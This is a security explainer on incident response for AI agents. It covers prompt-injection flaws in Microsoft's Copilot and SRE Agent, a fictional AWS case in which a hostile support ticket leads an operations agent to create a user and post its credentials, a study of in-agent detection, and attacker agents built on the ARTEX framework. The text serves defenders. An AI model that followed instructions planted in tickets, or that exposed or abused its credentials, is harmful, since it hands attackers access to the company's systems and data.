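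An attacker who used this fault would have changed something in the customer's own tenant. Organisations could therefore check for an attack without relying on Microsoft, by searching their audit logs for new owners and new passwords, provided the logs went back far enough. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relays advice to run this search.

With the SRE Agent, a customer that wants an answer about the past has to ask Microsoft. It should request specific facts:

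- the first and last dates on which an outsider could have connected
- the period that the connection logs cover, and whether they record the visitor's tenant
- any connection to the customer's agent from another tenant, with its start and end times
- the agent sessions that were running at those times

SecurityV0 emphasises the visitor's tenant because a log of user names would be hard to interpret without showing which users belong to another organisation. Microsoft may be unable to answer some of these questions, but even a partial answer, such as "our logs begin in January", is more useful to an investigator than "no action required".

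### What customers could do after the fix

A customer can act without waiting for the provider's answer. SecurityV0 recommends working out which sessions ran while the flaw was open, which systems they touched, which commands returned sensitive output and which credentials might need replacing. This requires transcripts of the agent's sessions, which some companies won't have kept.

Suppose a company has transcripts of 400 sessions from the period. A search finds that the agent displayed nine credentials, of which four still work. Staff should replace those four before investigating whether anyone misused them, because an eavesdropper could be using them at that moment. They should then search the company's own logs for any use of all nine from unfamiliar addresses after the agent displayed them. An expired credential might have worked for a few hours, which is long enough to copy a database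 or create another account.

If an outsider used a displayed password, that use should appear in the company's own logs for the system it opened. The SOC can then follow its existing playbook for stolen credentials. If the logs show nothing unusual, the company has some reassurance that nobody misused the passwords, but the logs can't show who, if anyone, saw them.

Without transcripts, the safe course is to replace every long-lived credential the agent could have displayed. The permission review can provide the list if the reviewer looked for credentials in the places the agent could read. Replacing them might take an afternoon for a narrowly confined agent, but it could take weeks and cause outages if the agent could read most of an Azure subscription. In that case, some companies would reasonably replace only the most powerful credentials unless evidence of access emerged.

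Some of the exposed information can't be replaced the way a password can. The agent's reasoning might describe which server keeps failing or which firewall rule engineers had relaxed to restore a service. The company can correct the weaknesses it finds in the transcripts, but an eavesdropper would still know how its network is arranged. EchoLeak has the same problem, because the most valuable items there were probably emails and documents rather than passwords.

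Staff can take similar precautions for the future by setting up the agent to use temporary credentials and keep secrets out of command output. They can also export session transcripts to storage they control, but they should restrict access to these copies, which would reveal as much as the stream.

### Responsibility models from Microsoft, AWS and CoSAI

EchoLeak is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's rule that customers are accountable for mitigating prompt injection. The finder knew of no setting that would have stopped the attack, and only Microsoft could change how Copilot handled email. Microsoft treated the flaw as its own to fix. Customers can reasonably be held accountable for what they let Copilot read, but not for whether it follows instructions from a stranger.

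The rule will matter more as Copilot gains new abilities. Microsoft (2026) notes that Copilot can now send email and update calendars, so an injection that once distorted a summary could now trigger an action. Customers can also build their own agents with Microsoft's tools and connect them to business systems. They have much more control over these agents, so it is fairer to hold them accountable for prompt injection.

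AWS published a framework specifically for agents. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts them by agency, meaning what an agent is able to do, and autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human approval. AWS illustrates its four scopes with a calendar assistant:

| Scope | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds a free time, and a person books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a booking and waits for approval |
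| 3. Supervised agency | Books the meeting itself after a person asks for one |
| 4. Full agency | Notices from meeting notes that people want to meet, and books it unprompted |

For each scope, AWS lists controls under six headings: identity, memory and data, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and coordination with other systems. The controls become stricter as agents gain independence. The matrix helps a company decide how much protection an agent needs, but it groups controls by type rather than by who must supply them. "Agent authentication", for example, could be the job of AWS, a software vendor or the customer, depending on who built the agent.

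The two Microsoft flaws also show the limits of sorting agents by what they can change. An assistant that only looks things up belongs in Scope 1, where AWS expects the lightest controls, yet EchoLeak required only the ability to read. For more independent agents, AWS recommends recording their reasoning as well as their actions. The shorter overview, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, adds that the logs should reveal tampering. Such logs help investigators, but the SRE Agent's gateway exposed a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, so more detailed logs need stronger protection.

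AWS's product documentation divides duties more directly. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers AWS's service for running AI models, makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service itself and customers responsible for those on their own side. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the usual shared-responsibility principle to a platform on which customers build agents. If that platform had a flaw like the SRE Agent's, AWS would repair its gateway and the customer would replace its credentials. But the principle doesn't establish who must find out whether an outsider had connected, or whether the customer may see the evidence.

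Independent guidance doesn't settle this either. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), a guest article for the Cloud Security Alliance, builds on AWS's four scopes, so it starts from the same question of how much control an agent needs. CoSAI, which isn't tied to one provider, comes closer by advising the parties to settle incident roles by contract, but it leaves them to write the terms.

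### Who owes which duty

The table applies the general rules from Microsoft, AWS and CoSAI to the two kinds of agent. It is an interpretation, since none of the three organizations divides the duties in quite this way. "Unclear" marks a duty that none of them clearly assigns.

| Duty | Agent run by the provider | Agent built by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider selects and updates it | Customer selects and tests it, and the model's host runs it. **Unclear:** who must warn of an update that weakens resistance to hostile text |
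| Agent software | Provider writes and repairs it | Customer writes and repairs it, and the provider maintains the platform underneath |
| Identity | Customer decides who may use the agent and what it may access; provider checks tokens and keeps tenants apart | Customer sets up identities and permissions; provider runs the identity service |
| Connected tools | Customer decides what to connect. **Unclear:** who tests the combination for prompt injection | Customer tests the combination; each tool's vendor secures its own service |
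| Logs | Provider holds the service's internal logs. **Unclear:** how long it must keep them and whether customers may see them | Customer records prompts and tool calls. **Unclear:** access to the platform's internal logs |
| Incident notice | Provider announces the flaw. **Unclear:** whether it must tell each exposed customer, and what it must tell them | Customer informs its own users and regulators. **Unclear:** what the provider must report about faults in the platform |

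The provider-run agent has advantages in the first two rows. Microsoft could protect every SRE Agent customer by changing one gateway. If hundreds of companies had each built their own agent with the same mistake, some would have taken months to fix it and others would never have heard about it. But customers of a provider-run agent give up evidence, so the unclear duties about logs and notice matter most for these agents.

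Existing contracts and data protection law may require notice when a provider knows that somebody has taken data. They are less likely to help when a flaw was open for months and nobody knows whether anyone used it. Microsoft published a record of the SRE Agent flaw for "further transparency", although the repair did not require this because customers had nothing to install. But the public record is the same for every reader, so a customer cannot learn from it which of its own sessions an outsider could have watched.

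Customers need notice of changes as well as of flaws, because they can't take responsibility for settings they don't know about. The analyst firm Securosis objected when AWS introduced data retention together with new models on Bedrock. It accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings, but complained that AWS had given no warning of a choice that applied to a whole account.

A company buying a provider-run agent can try to settle these duties in advance. SecurityV0 suggests asking for proof that the provider keeps tenants apart, records who connects and protects any secrets in the stream. A contract could require the provider to report any flaw that might have let outsiders read the customer's sessions within a fixed number of days. The report would give the dates, the type of data and the results of a log search. A large provider may refuse to negotiate such terms with a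 small customer. It may also object that reporting every theoretical exposure would make the serious cases harder to notice, which is a fair reason to limit the clause to flaws that crossed the boundary between tenants or sent data outside. The clause should also set a minimum period for keeping connection logs, so that they still exist when the provider has to search them.

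## Tracing and stopping one agent across three cloud accounts

Microsoft's customers had to rely on Microsoft for most of the evidence about Copilot and the SRE Agent. A company that runs its own agent holds the evidence itself, but if the agent works in several accounts, the logs are in several places and different teams have the authority to stop it. The incident below is fictional, but its roles, credentials and logs behave as AWS documents them.

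### Three accounts and two borrowed roles

A software company uses an operations agent to investigate support tickets and repair faults. The agent runs on a server in a tools account, under a role called ops-agent. It works in the development account by borrowing a role called dev-diagnose, and from there it can borrow prod-repair in the production account. The company releases its software along the same path, so the production account already trusted dev-diagnose when the company deployed the agent.

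To assume a role, the agent sends AWS an AssumeRole request. AWS checks that ops-agent has permission to make the request and that dev-diagnose's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, allows it. AWS then returns a temporary credential made up of an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. Anyone who has the credential can act as dev-diagnose until it expires.

A session lasts one hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours, according to AWS's *API AssumeRole*. Using one role's credentials to assume another is called role chaining, and AWS limits a chained session to one hour. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, that limit doesn't apply to software that gets its role from the server it runs on, so ops-agent itself keeps working for as long as the server does.

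The one-hour limit is weaker than it sounds because each new AssumeRole request starts another hour. detection.fyi's *AWS STS Role Chaining*, a copy of a detection rule from the security company Elastic, warns that intruders can keep their access this way. The rule alerts the first time one role assumes another. It would not have helped here because dev-diagnose assumes prod-repair at every release.

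### The hostile ticket

| Time | Event | Where there is a record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | An outsider submits ticket 8841 about failed exports, with instructions for the agent in the text | Ticket system |
| 14:05 | Lena, a support engineer, asks the agent to investigate | Agent's own records |
| 14:06 | The agent assumes dev-diagnose until 15:06 | Tools and development logs |
| 14:09 | It creates a user called export-test, with an access key that doesn't expire | Development log |
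| 14:12 | It tries to assume prod-admin, and AWS refuses | Development log |
| 14:13 | It assumes prod-repair until 15:13 | Development and production logs |
| 14:15 | It reads a settings file that contains a database password | Agent's own records |
| 14:16 | It posts "diagnostic results" on the ticket, including the password, the new user's key and the credentials for both sessions | Ticket system and agent's own records |
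| 14:31 | Someone at an unfamiliar address uses the prod-repair credentials to share a copy of the customer database with an outside account | Production log |
| 14:34 | An alarm about the shared database reaches the SOC | Monitoring system |

Two of these events are missing from the production log. According to its logging documentation, AWS does not record a refused cross-account request in the target account's log, so production's administrators cannot see that somebody tried to become prod-admin. The company had also not turned on logging for individual file reads, so the log doesn't show that the agent read the password.

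A permission review could have prevented much of this. A reviewer would probably have asked why a diagnostic role could create users and why an agent that reads customers' tickets could reach production. A prompt-injection test with a hostile ticket might have shown that the agent would print its own credentials. After 14:16, the attacker no longer needed the agent, and responders were mostly dealing with stolen credentials.

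### The confused deputy

The ticket's author had no access to any of the three accounts, but got the agent to use its access. Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as a case where someone without permission to do something can coerce a more privileged party into doing it. Dehghantanha treats it as a form of privilege escalation, in which an attacker goes from writing text to running code or using restricted services.

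AWS has a remedy for an older version of the problem. Suppose a monitoring vendor has a role in each customer's account. A dishonest customer could give the vendor the name of another customer's role and ask for a report on it. To prevent this, the vendor assigns each customer an external ID and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. In AWS's example, the other customer's role accepts only the ID 12345, so a request made for the dishonest customer, whose ID is 67890, fails.

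An external ID would not have stopped the hostile ticket. That safeguard relies on the vendor's software tracking which customer it is serving. Here the agent was serving Lena, and the attacker's instructions were in the material she had asked it to read. Limiting the agent to permissions Lena also holds would have helped only if she lacked permission to repair production systems.

A better rule for this agent would base its access on whose text it has read. While working on a customer's ticket, it could have read-only access to development, and a person would have to approve any session in production. This would slow the agent's main job, because most tickets come from outside. The company could reduce the delay by letting the agent make a few harmless repairs, such as restarting the export service, without approval.

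### Following the keys back to the agent

The SOC starts with the production log entry for 14:31. The entry contains the role prod-repair, an access key ID, an IP address and the session name "diag". The agent, Lena and the ticket are not in it. AWS normally logs an action taken with an assumed role under the role's identity, and its table of log contents describes such entries as "Role identity only (no user)".

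AWS published a method for tracing these actions in November 2016, when it began recording AssumeRole requests in the account that owns the role as well as in the caller's. In AWS's example, an administrator finds that someone has deleted a storage folder in production and traces the deletion to a user called Alice in development. The ticket incident needs the same steps twice, because the agent went through two roles:

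1. In the production log, find the AssumeRole entry that issued the access key ID used at 14:31. It is the entry from 14:13. It identifies the caller only by account number and an internal identifier, but it also contains a shared event ID.
2. In the development log, find the entry with the same shared event ID. The caller was dev-diagnose, using a different access key ID.
3. Still in the development log, find the entry that issued that key. It is from 14:06 and has a shared event ID of its own.
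4. In the tools log, find the matching entry. The caller was ops-agent.

The SOC should then search for everything else done with each key. In this case, the development key was used to create export-test. The production key was used from two addresses, the agent's server and an unfamiliar one, which is good evidence that somebody copied the credentials. Responders need to sort the results by time, because AWS's log files are not in any particular order.

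The SOC can finish this search in 12 minutes because it already has access to all three logs. If it had to ask the development team for access, the search could take hours. AWS notes that when one of the accounts belongs to another company, the search depends on that company's voluntary cooperation.

### Labels that survive a change of role

The session name could have made the search easier. The caller chooses it, and a trust policy can require one, but the caller can choose a new name each time it assumes another role. The agent chose "Diag", which could have meant anything.

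Source identity is more useful. It is a short label that the caller sets when it assumes a role, and it appears in the log entry for each action in the session. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the label during the session, and it carries over when the role assumes another role. The company could have set it to "ops-agent.lena.run-5527" to identify the agent, the user and the run.

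| | Production log as it was | With a source identity |
|---|---|---|
| Role | prod-repair | prod-repair |
| Session name | diag | diag |
| Source identity | None | ops-agent.lena.run-5527 |
| Searches needed to find the agent | Four, in three accounts | None |

The label would also have appeared on the attacker's action at 14:31, because the attacker was using the same session. It shows where a session began, but not necessarily who is using it. An investigator who took the label literally might have accused Lena of sharing the database.

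AWS does not check that the label is true. A hijacked agent that sets its own label could use someone else's name, so a separate program that the model cannot influence should make the AssumeRole requests. That program could also keep the credentials from the agent, which would then have had none to post on the ticket.

Setting a source identity across accounts requires permission in both the caller's policy and the target role's trust policy. If either permission is missing, the request to assume the role fails, so AWS recommends testing the setup outside production first. Engineers can't use AWS's web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity, which is one reason to give the agent separate roles from theirs.

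Two newer AWS features provide other labels. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions that carry the ID of a person from the company's AWS sign-in directory. AWS logs that ID with every action the role takes. In March 2026, AWS (2026) described two markers for requests that agents make through servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The markers let administrators write different rules for agents and people. AWS adds them automatically on the servers it manages, but a company that runs its own server must label requests some other way.

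### From an action to a prompt

None of these labels shows why the agent acted. The company's own records of the prompt and what the agent read can help explain that, but investigators need a reliable way to match those records to AWS's logs.

Matching by time alone becomes difficult when an agent handles several tickets at once. A better method uses the request ID that AWS returns with each response and also writes in its log. The program that runs the agent's tools can save this ID next to the tool call and the run number:

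| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Run | 5527, started by Lena |
| Text read before the call | Ticket 8841, as it was at 14:05 |
| Tool call | Create user export-test |
| AWS request ID | The ID in the development log entry for 14:09 |

With this record, an investigator can trace the new user to the ticket in one step, or start from the ticket and list every AWS request the agent made after reading it. The attacker's own requests will have no such record, which helps the investigator tell them apart from the agent's.

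Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter it. These records show only the order of events. To be more confident that the ticket caused the actions, testers would have to give the same ticket to a copy of the agent several times.

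### What still works after the agent stops

At 14:46 the SOC knows which agent was involved. Switching the agent off would not disable the credentials on the ticket, because AWS doesn't check whether the agent is still running.

| What the attacker has | How long it works if the company only stops the agent |
|---|---|
| prod-repair session | Until 15:13 |
| dev-diagnose session | Until 15:06, but it can open a new production session just before then, which would last until about 16:06 |
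| Key for export-test | Until somebody disables it |
| Database password | Until somebody changes it |

The key is the most dangerous item in the long run because the attacker could return with it next month and follow the same path into production. Any user in the company's development account with the right permission can assume dev-diagnose, and the agent gave export-test that permission.

### Containment in order

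The production team should take some measures before the search finishes. As soon as the alarm arrives, it should withdraw the outside account's access to the database copy, although the attacker may already have made another copy. The team can also attach a rule to prod-repair that denies every action. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says such a rule applies to sessions that have already started, though policy changes may take a few minutes to work. The rule would also stop any release in progress, so the team may hesitate to use it then.

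In the constructed incident it does hesitate, and containment begins after the search.

**Stopping the agent (14:47).** The platform team, which controls the tools account, halts the agent and cancels its scheduled runs. The team keeps the server and the agent's memory for the investigators. Halting the agent interrupts its work on other tickets, so somebody must check for unfinished repairs. An engineer will also have to restart any faulty servers tonight, which the agent normally does.

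At 14:52, the development and production teams block new sessions by removing the callers from the trust policies of dev-diagnose and prod-repair. Nobody, including export-test and the engineers who handle releases, can now start a session with either role. Without this step, an attacker could replace each session as fast as the responders ended it.

**Invalidate existing sessions (14:58).** The teams use AWS's "Revoke active sessions" function on both roles, and on ops-agent in case the agent printed that role's credentials too. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this adds a rule to the role that denies all actions to sessions that began before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. Sessions that start later are unaffected, so the teams had to block new ones first.

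"Revoke" is a slightly loose term here. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can withdraw a temporary credential once AWS has issued it. The credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions at each request and now refuses every request. An explicit denial is safer than deleting the role's permissions, because a storage folder may have its own policy that still gives the role access.

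Revocation affects everybody using the role. AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work, and engineers who use its command-line program may have to delete old credentials from their computers before they can sign in again. If the company had used source identity, the teams could have denied only sessions labelled with run 5527, without affecting the engineers. A central team could apply a similar rule to all three accounts through a service control policy, an organisation-wide rule that AWS describes as a way to cut off a particular user.

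**Replacing exposed secrets (by 15:20).** The database team changes the password and updates the services that use it. The team needs a list of those services because any it misses will fail. The development team disables export-test's key. Revoking role sessions didn't affect that key because it belongs to a user and doesn't expire. Somebody also removes the agent's post from the ticket, though the ticket system may already have emailed it to the attacker.

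**Checking for new identities (rest of the day).** The SOC searches all three logs for users, keys, roles and trust policies created or changed after 14:06. If it finds a new identity, it traces what that identity did, and continues until it finds nothing new. The teams should reopen the roles only after this search, because an identity they missed could use them again.

Each revocation requires permission to change the account's policies. A SOC that can only read logs can trace the agent but has to call three teams to stop it. The company could give responders an emergency role in every account, with the steps written out in advance. That role would be more powerful than any the agent has, so the agent must not be able to access it, and any use of it should raise an alarm.

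### Azure and Google Cloud

In Azure, an agent often doesn't need to assume roles. One service principal can have permissions in several subscriptions of the same tenant, and each subscription's log shows it as the caller. This makes the agent easier to trace, but disabling the service principal stops its work in every subscription. Access tokens it already has may still work for another hour or so, so responders should also remove its permissions.

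Google Cloud lets one service account temporarily impersonate another, which is closer to AWS's system. Its audit logs can list the intermediate accounts in a chain of impersonations, so an investigator may need fewer searches.

### AIR: incident response inside the agent

The attacker had access to the production session for 42 minutes, from 14:16 to 14:58. The alarm came after 18 minutes, the search took another 12, and containment took the last 12. Better labels and prepared roles could shorten the search and containment, but shortening the first 18 minutes would require faster detection.

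*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, February 2026) puts detection and response inside the agent's own working loop. A developer writes rules with three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that tells the agent how to respond. One example rule applies when the agent runs code. It checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, tells the agent to delete the copy and look for others.

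After each use of the tool, the agent's model checks whether the description fits what just happened. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy, abandons its task, and then writes a rule to block similar plans before it acts on them.

The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on a coding agent, an agent doing household tasks and an agent using a web browser. They counted only runs in which something harmful happened. The totals below add up their results by category.

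| Agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | False alarms on safe tasks | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | Not tested | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 0 of 50 | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 0 of 35 | 12 seconds | 26 seconds |

When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own response, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The blocking rules also seem to work on similar tasks. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none.

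These good results came under favourable conditions. The researchers based their rules on the risk categories in the test sets and then tested the agents on those categories. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection on coding tasks fell to about 85%. With AIR, safe tasks took at least 40% longer for the two agents whose delay the researchers measured.

AIR also acts after the tool call, when some harm can't be undone. The researchers did not score remediation for 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident, including deleting files and posting them online, because the effects were irreversible. In the ticket incident, a rule against creating users could have stopped the agent within half a minute of 14:09, before it reached production, but a rule against posting credentials would have acted only after the attacker could read them.

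Another difficulty is that the agent has to judge itself. The browser tests included phishing and misleading text, but nobody tried to write text that would also fool the check. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. The remedies also depend on the agent's own tools. To revoke its sessions in AWS, the agent would need permission to change policies on its own roles, and a hijacked agent could use that permission to give itself more access.

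### Automatic shut-off and false alarms

The AWS and SANS specialists describe a circuit breaker outside the model that suspends the agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. Containment then simultaneously revokes the agent's credentials and sessions, blocks its outgoing traffic, disables its tools, and restricts its access to data while increasing logging. Software that can do all this in three accounts could have completed the work done between 14:47 and 14:58 in a few minutes, most of them spent waiting for policy changes to take effect.

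The argument against automatic shut-off is that it will sometimes stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is encouraging, but by the usual rule of thumb the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. The browser agent also failed to finish 27 of its 35 safe tasks, so many of those runs poorly represented normal work. The coding agent, which is most like an operations agent, was not tested for false alarms.

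Suppose the company's agent handles 400 tickets a day, and each wrongful stop costs $200 in engineers' time and delay. False alarms on 0.5% of tickets would stop the agent twice a day, costing $146,000 a year. If a hijacking that costs $1 million has a one-in-five chance of happening each year, and the shut-off would prevent it, the expected saving is $200,000 a year, so the shut-off is worthwhile. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the stops would cost about $1 million a year, and the company would do better to have a person check each alarm.

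The calculation also depends on what the shut-off stops. Ending one run delays one ticket, but revoking prod-repair interrupts every engineer who uses it, perhaps during an outage. False alarms are most likely during outages, because the agent and the engineers are both doing unusual things. The company could therefore end a run on weak evidence, such as an odd sequence of tool calls. It could reserve automatic revocation of a shared role for actions that are rarely legitimate, such as sharing the customer database with an unknown account.

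Rules about specific actions can also start working immediately. For rules that look for unusual behaviour, the AWS and SANS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning, so the agent would run for about a month before those rules were tuned. In this incident, a rule that ends any ticket run in which the agent creates a user would have acted 25 minutes before the SOC's alarm.

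## Barracuda, November 2026: an attacker's agents in about ten cloud accounts

In November 2026, an intruder's agents worked through the cloud accounts of Barracuda, a security company best known for its email products. The company in the constructed incident could switch off its own agent, but Barracuda could only revoke the credentials the intruder's agents were using. By the time it learned of the agents, they had apparently finished.

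Barracuda published an advisory for customers on 10 November. A day later, its chief information security officer, Kjoelen (2026), gave a fuller account in *Forty-four hours*.

### The vendor's key and where it led

Barracuda had given an AI vendor a cloud access key for an earlier project and didn't retire it when the vendor finished the work. In October somebody broke into the vendor's development environment and apparently found the key there. Reed (2026), in the security newsletter *SecBlog Weekly 012*, says the key was in a configuration file in the vendor's GitHub repository. The vendor had been careless too, but Kjoelen accepts the blame, saying "That is on us."

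| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November, 04:33 | The attacker first uses the key, and within minutes is mapping what it can reach |
| Next 24 hours | Secrets stored in the cloud accounts lead to a data analytics system, then to a token for the company's source code, then to Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run applications) |
| 2 November, early hours | Access to the source code leads to the secrets of the build system, which turns code into finished software. This takes just under four hours |
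| 2 November, 23:31 | Last activity that Barracuda recorded |
| 4 November | Barracuda learns of the intrusion |

The stored secrets included AWS access keys and passwords for Azure service principals, so a single AWS-style key could lead to access to another provider's cloud. The attacker reached about ten cloud accounts in all.

Kjoelen says this took "roughly 44 hours", but the first and last times he gives are 42 hours and 58 minutes apart. Either he rounded up or Barracuda counted an event it didn't date. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the response.

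The attacker also left a backdoor, a way back in without the vendor's key, so revoking that key would not have ended the incident.

### Discovery and notice to customers

According to Cimpanu (2026), in *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud*, the AI vendor told Barracuda about the breach, and one of Barracuda's engineers noticed unusual activity on their account. By then the last recorded activity was more than a day old. Although Barracuda's business includes monitoring other companies' systems, neither warning in Cimpanu's account came from an automated alarm.

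Speed is only part of the explanation. This attack lasted almost two days, from Sunday through all of Monday, whereas a ten-minute attack may be over before anyone can read the alert. If a single alert had reached the right person on Sunday afternoon, they could have stopped the work on the build system.

Some of the accounts managed Barracuda's extended detection and response (XDR) service, which collects security data from customers' systems and needs credentials to do so. An intruder with those credentials might have been able to enter the customers' systems. Barracuda found no direct evidence that the attacker had viewed the credentials, but its logs were too sparse to rule it out, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, a Dutch news report. The company assumed the attacker had viewed them and replaced every key within the attacker's reach.

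Reed reports that Barracuda advised users of two XDR integrations to revoke their credentials and create new ones. UA.News' *FBI*, relaying a TechCrunch story, says Barracuda changed all customer credentials itself. Reed's version is more likely, since Cimpanu also describes Barracuda telling some customers to reissue theirs, and customers usually have to issue the credentials for their own systems. Barracuda hasn't disclosed how many customers it advised to do this.

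Barracuda's notice was more useful than the one Microsoft gave about the SRE Agent. Like Microsoft, Barracuda couldn't establish whether anyone had read the credentials, but it told customers which ones to replace.

### How ARTEX works

The attacker's agents labeled the things they created with names such as the letter "i" followed by a number. Kjoelen says these labels, the order of the steps and the routines for finding credentials and cryptocurrency wallets match ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. In penetration testing, a company pays or permits someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses.

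An operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal in ordinary language. A planner agent decides on the next step and assigns it to worker agents, which run common security tools. The workers add whatever they find to a shared map of the target, which the planner uses to choose the next steps. If one worker finds a database password in a settings file, the planner can send a second worker to try it while the first keeps searching. The map makes ten accounts much easier to manage, because a person doing this by hand would have to keep notes on every password and every place it might work, and would probably neglect some of them over a long weekend.

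In the cases Kjoelen has in mind, a human attacker typically steered ARTEX at important moments.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, names Claude, GPT and several Chinese models among the options. Attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable and don't noticeably resist requests presented as penetration testing.

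A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI, and the developer withdrew it on 8 October. By then many people had copies, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was available. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* points out that the count doesn't show how many belonged to criminals.

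The FBI says in its alert that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. It also describes the traffic as noisy, so defenders may get plenty of warnings but little time to act on them. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. It therefore adds little independent evidence, and if one of those reports also gives the three-hour figure, the alert is probably repeating it.

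An earlier warning would not have been enough by itself either. On 30 October, two days before the attack on Barracuda began, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on stopping such intrusions. But the vendor's key was still valid, and reading about ARTEX would not have helped anyone locate the key.

### A match with ARTEX does not identify the attacker

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) lists six groups that have used the tool, and anyone else could have downloaded a copy. Kjoelen therefore says that the match shows how the attacker worked but does not identify them.

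The order of the steps is now weaker evidence of who the attacker is. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as always looking for backups first. ARTEX's planner chooses much of the order, so two unrelated attackers using the same software and model may appear to have the same habits.

The search for cryptocurrency has the same problem. On one group of servers, the attacker's commands looked for wallet files and the phrases that unlock them, but Barracuda had no wallets there. Kjoelen says the intent was clear, and Cimpanu reports that Barracuda suspects a financially motivated group. That may be right, but Kjoelen also lists the wallet-hunting routines among ARTEX's built-in features, so the agents might have run the search whoever was using them.

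Connecting two victims takes more specific evidence. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz linked activity at more than a dozen organisations to one campaign, with varying confidence. The requests came from a distinctive build of boto3, a library that Python programs use to call AWS, and through overlapping pools of proxy addresses. The task numbers in the agents' labels also kept rising from one victim to the next. If one company's labels stop at i000412 and another's begin at i000413 an hour later, the same installation probably produced both, whereas a shared "i" prefix alone would prove very little.

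That campaign ran from late October to mid-November, and its labels resemble Barracuda's. Any attacker with a copy of ARTEX could have produced the resemblance, so it is not enough reason to add Barracuda to the list. Finding the server that ran the agents might not show who the attacker was either. McCarthy and Ramati say that many operators leave their control panels open to the internet, often with the default password, so a stranger could have used someone else's installation.

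Responders can revoke keys without knowing whose agents are using them. The attacker's identity matters more later, when the company talks to the police or has to judge whether an extortion demand is genuine.

### One intruder can look like several small problems

Sygnia, an Israeli security company, published a similar case in July 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* that a lone intruder did in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. The intruder got a key to one of the victim's AWS accounts through a flaw in an internet-facing application, then used AI to find more credentials, create ways to return, copy databases and disrupt services, all at the same time. The intruder's aim was extortion, and the disruption was meant to show the victim what the intruder could do.

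| | Barracuda | Sygnia's case |
|---|---|---|
| First credential | Key held by a former vendor | Key exposed through a flawed application |
| Duration | About 43 or 44 hours | About 72 hours |
| Apparent aim | Credentials, cryptocurrency and perhaps AI services | Extortion |
| Attempts to stay | A backdoor | New keys, new users and other backdoors |

Running the tasks in parallel makes the incident harder to recognise. The operations team may be trying to repair a stopped service while the SOC investigates a new user, and neither knows that the intruder is copying a database out through a third system. Sygnia says that gaps in the victim's visibility and monitoring helped the intruder.

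The difficulty grows when each cloud account has its own team. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes how an attacker using another AI attack framework used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days, an average of two per account. A team that watched only its own account might well have filed two minor alerts and closed both.

The alerts below are invented, but each has an innocent explanation that a busy analyst could accept.

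| Account | Alert | What the account's own team might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Partner projects | An old vendor key lists its permissions | The vendor is checking its connection |
| Data analytics | A service account signs in from a new address | Someone has moved the service |
| Development | Several short builds run at night | An engineer is working late |
| Production | AWS refuses 40 requests from one role | Somebody has misconfigured a release |

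These would be alarming if seen together within 24 hours. A central team can connect them quickly if one address is using keys from all four accounts, because no single vendor or engineer should have them all.

Grouping alerts by address is not enough, though. In the campaign Wiz investigated, almost every request came from a different home or internet-provider address, and one target received requests from more than 220 of them. A rule based on addresses would have treated one intruder as hundreds of separate ones. Grouping alerts by credential would be better, because a vendor key suddenly used from dozens of home connections is suspicious regardless of what it is used for next.

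The central team also has to work out how the intruder got from one credential to another. The tracing method for borrowed AWS roles is little help when the intruder has copied a password, because there is no shared event ID. AWS's log can show that someone read a stored secret, but not what the secret contained. A company therefore needs its own list of which credential is in which secret. With that list, an analyst who sees a key misused in production can look up which secret held it and check who had read that secret the night before.

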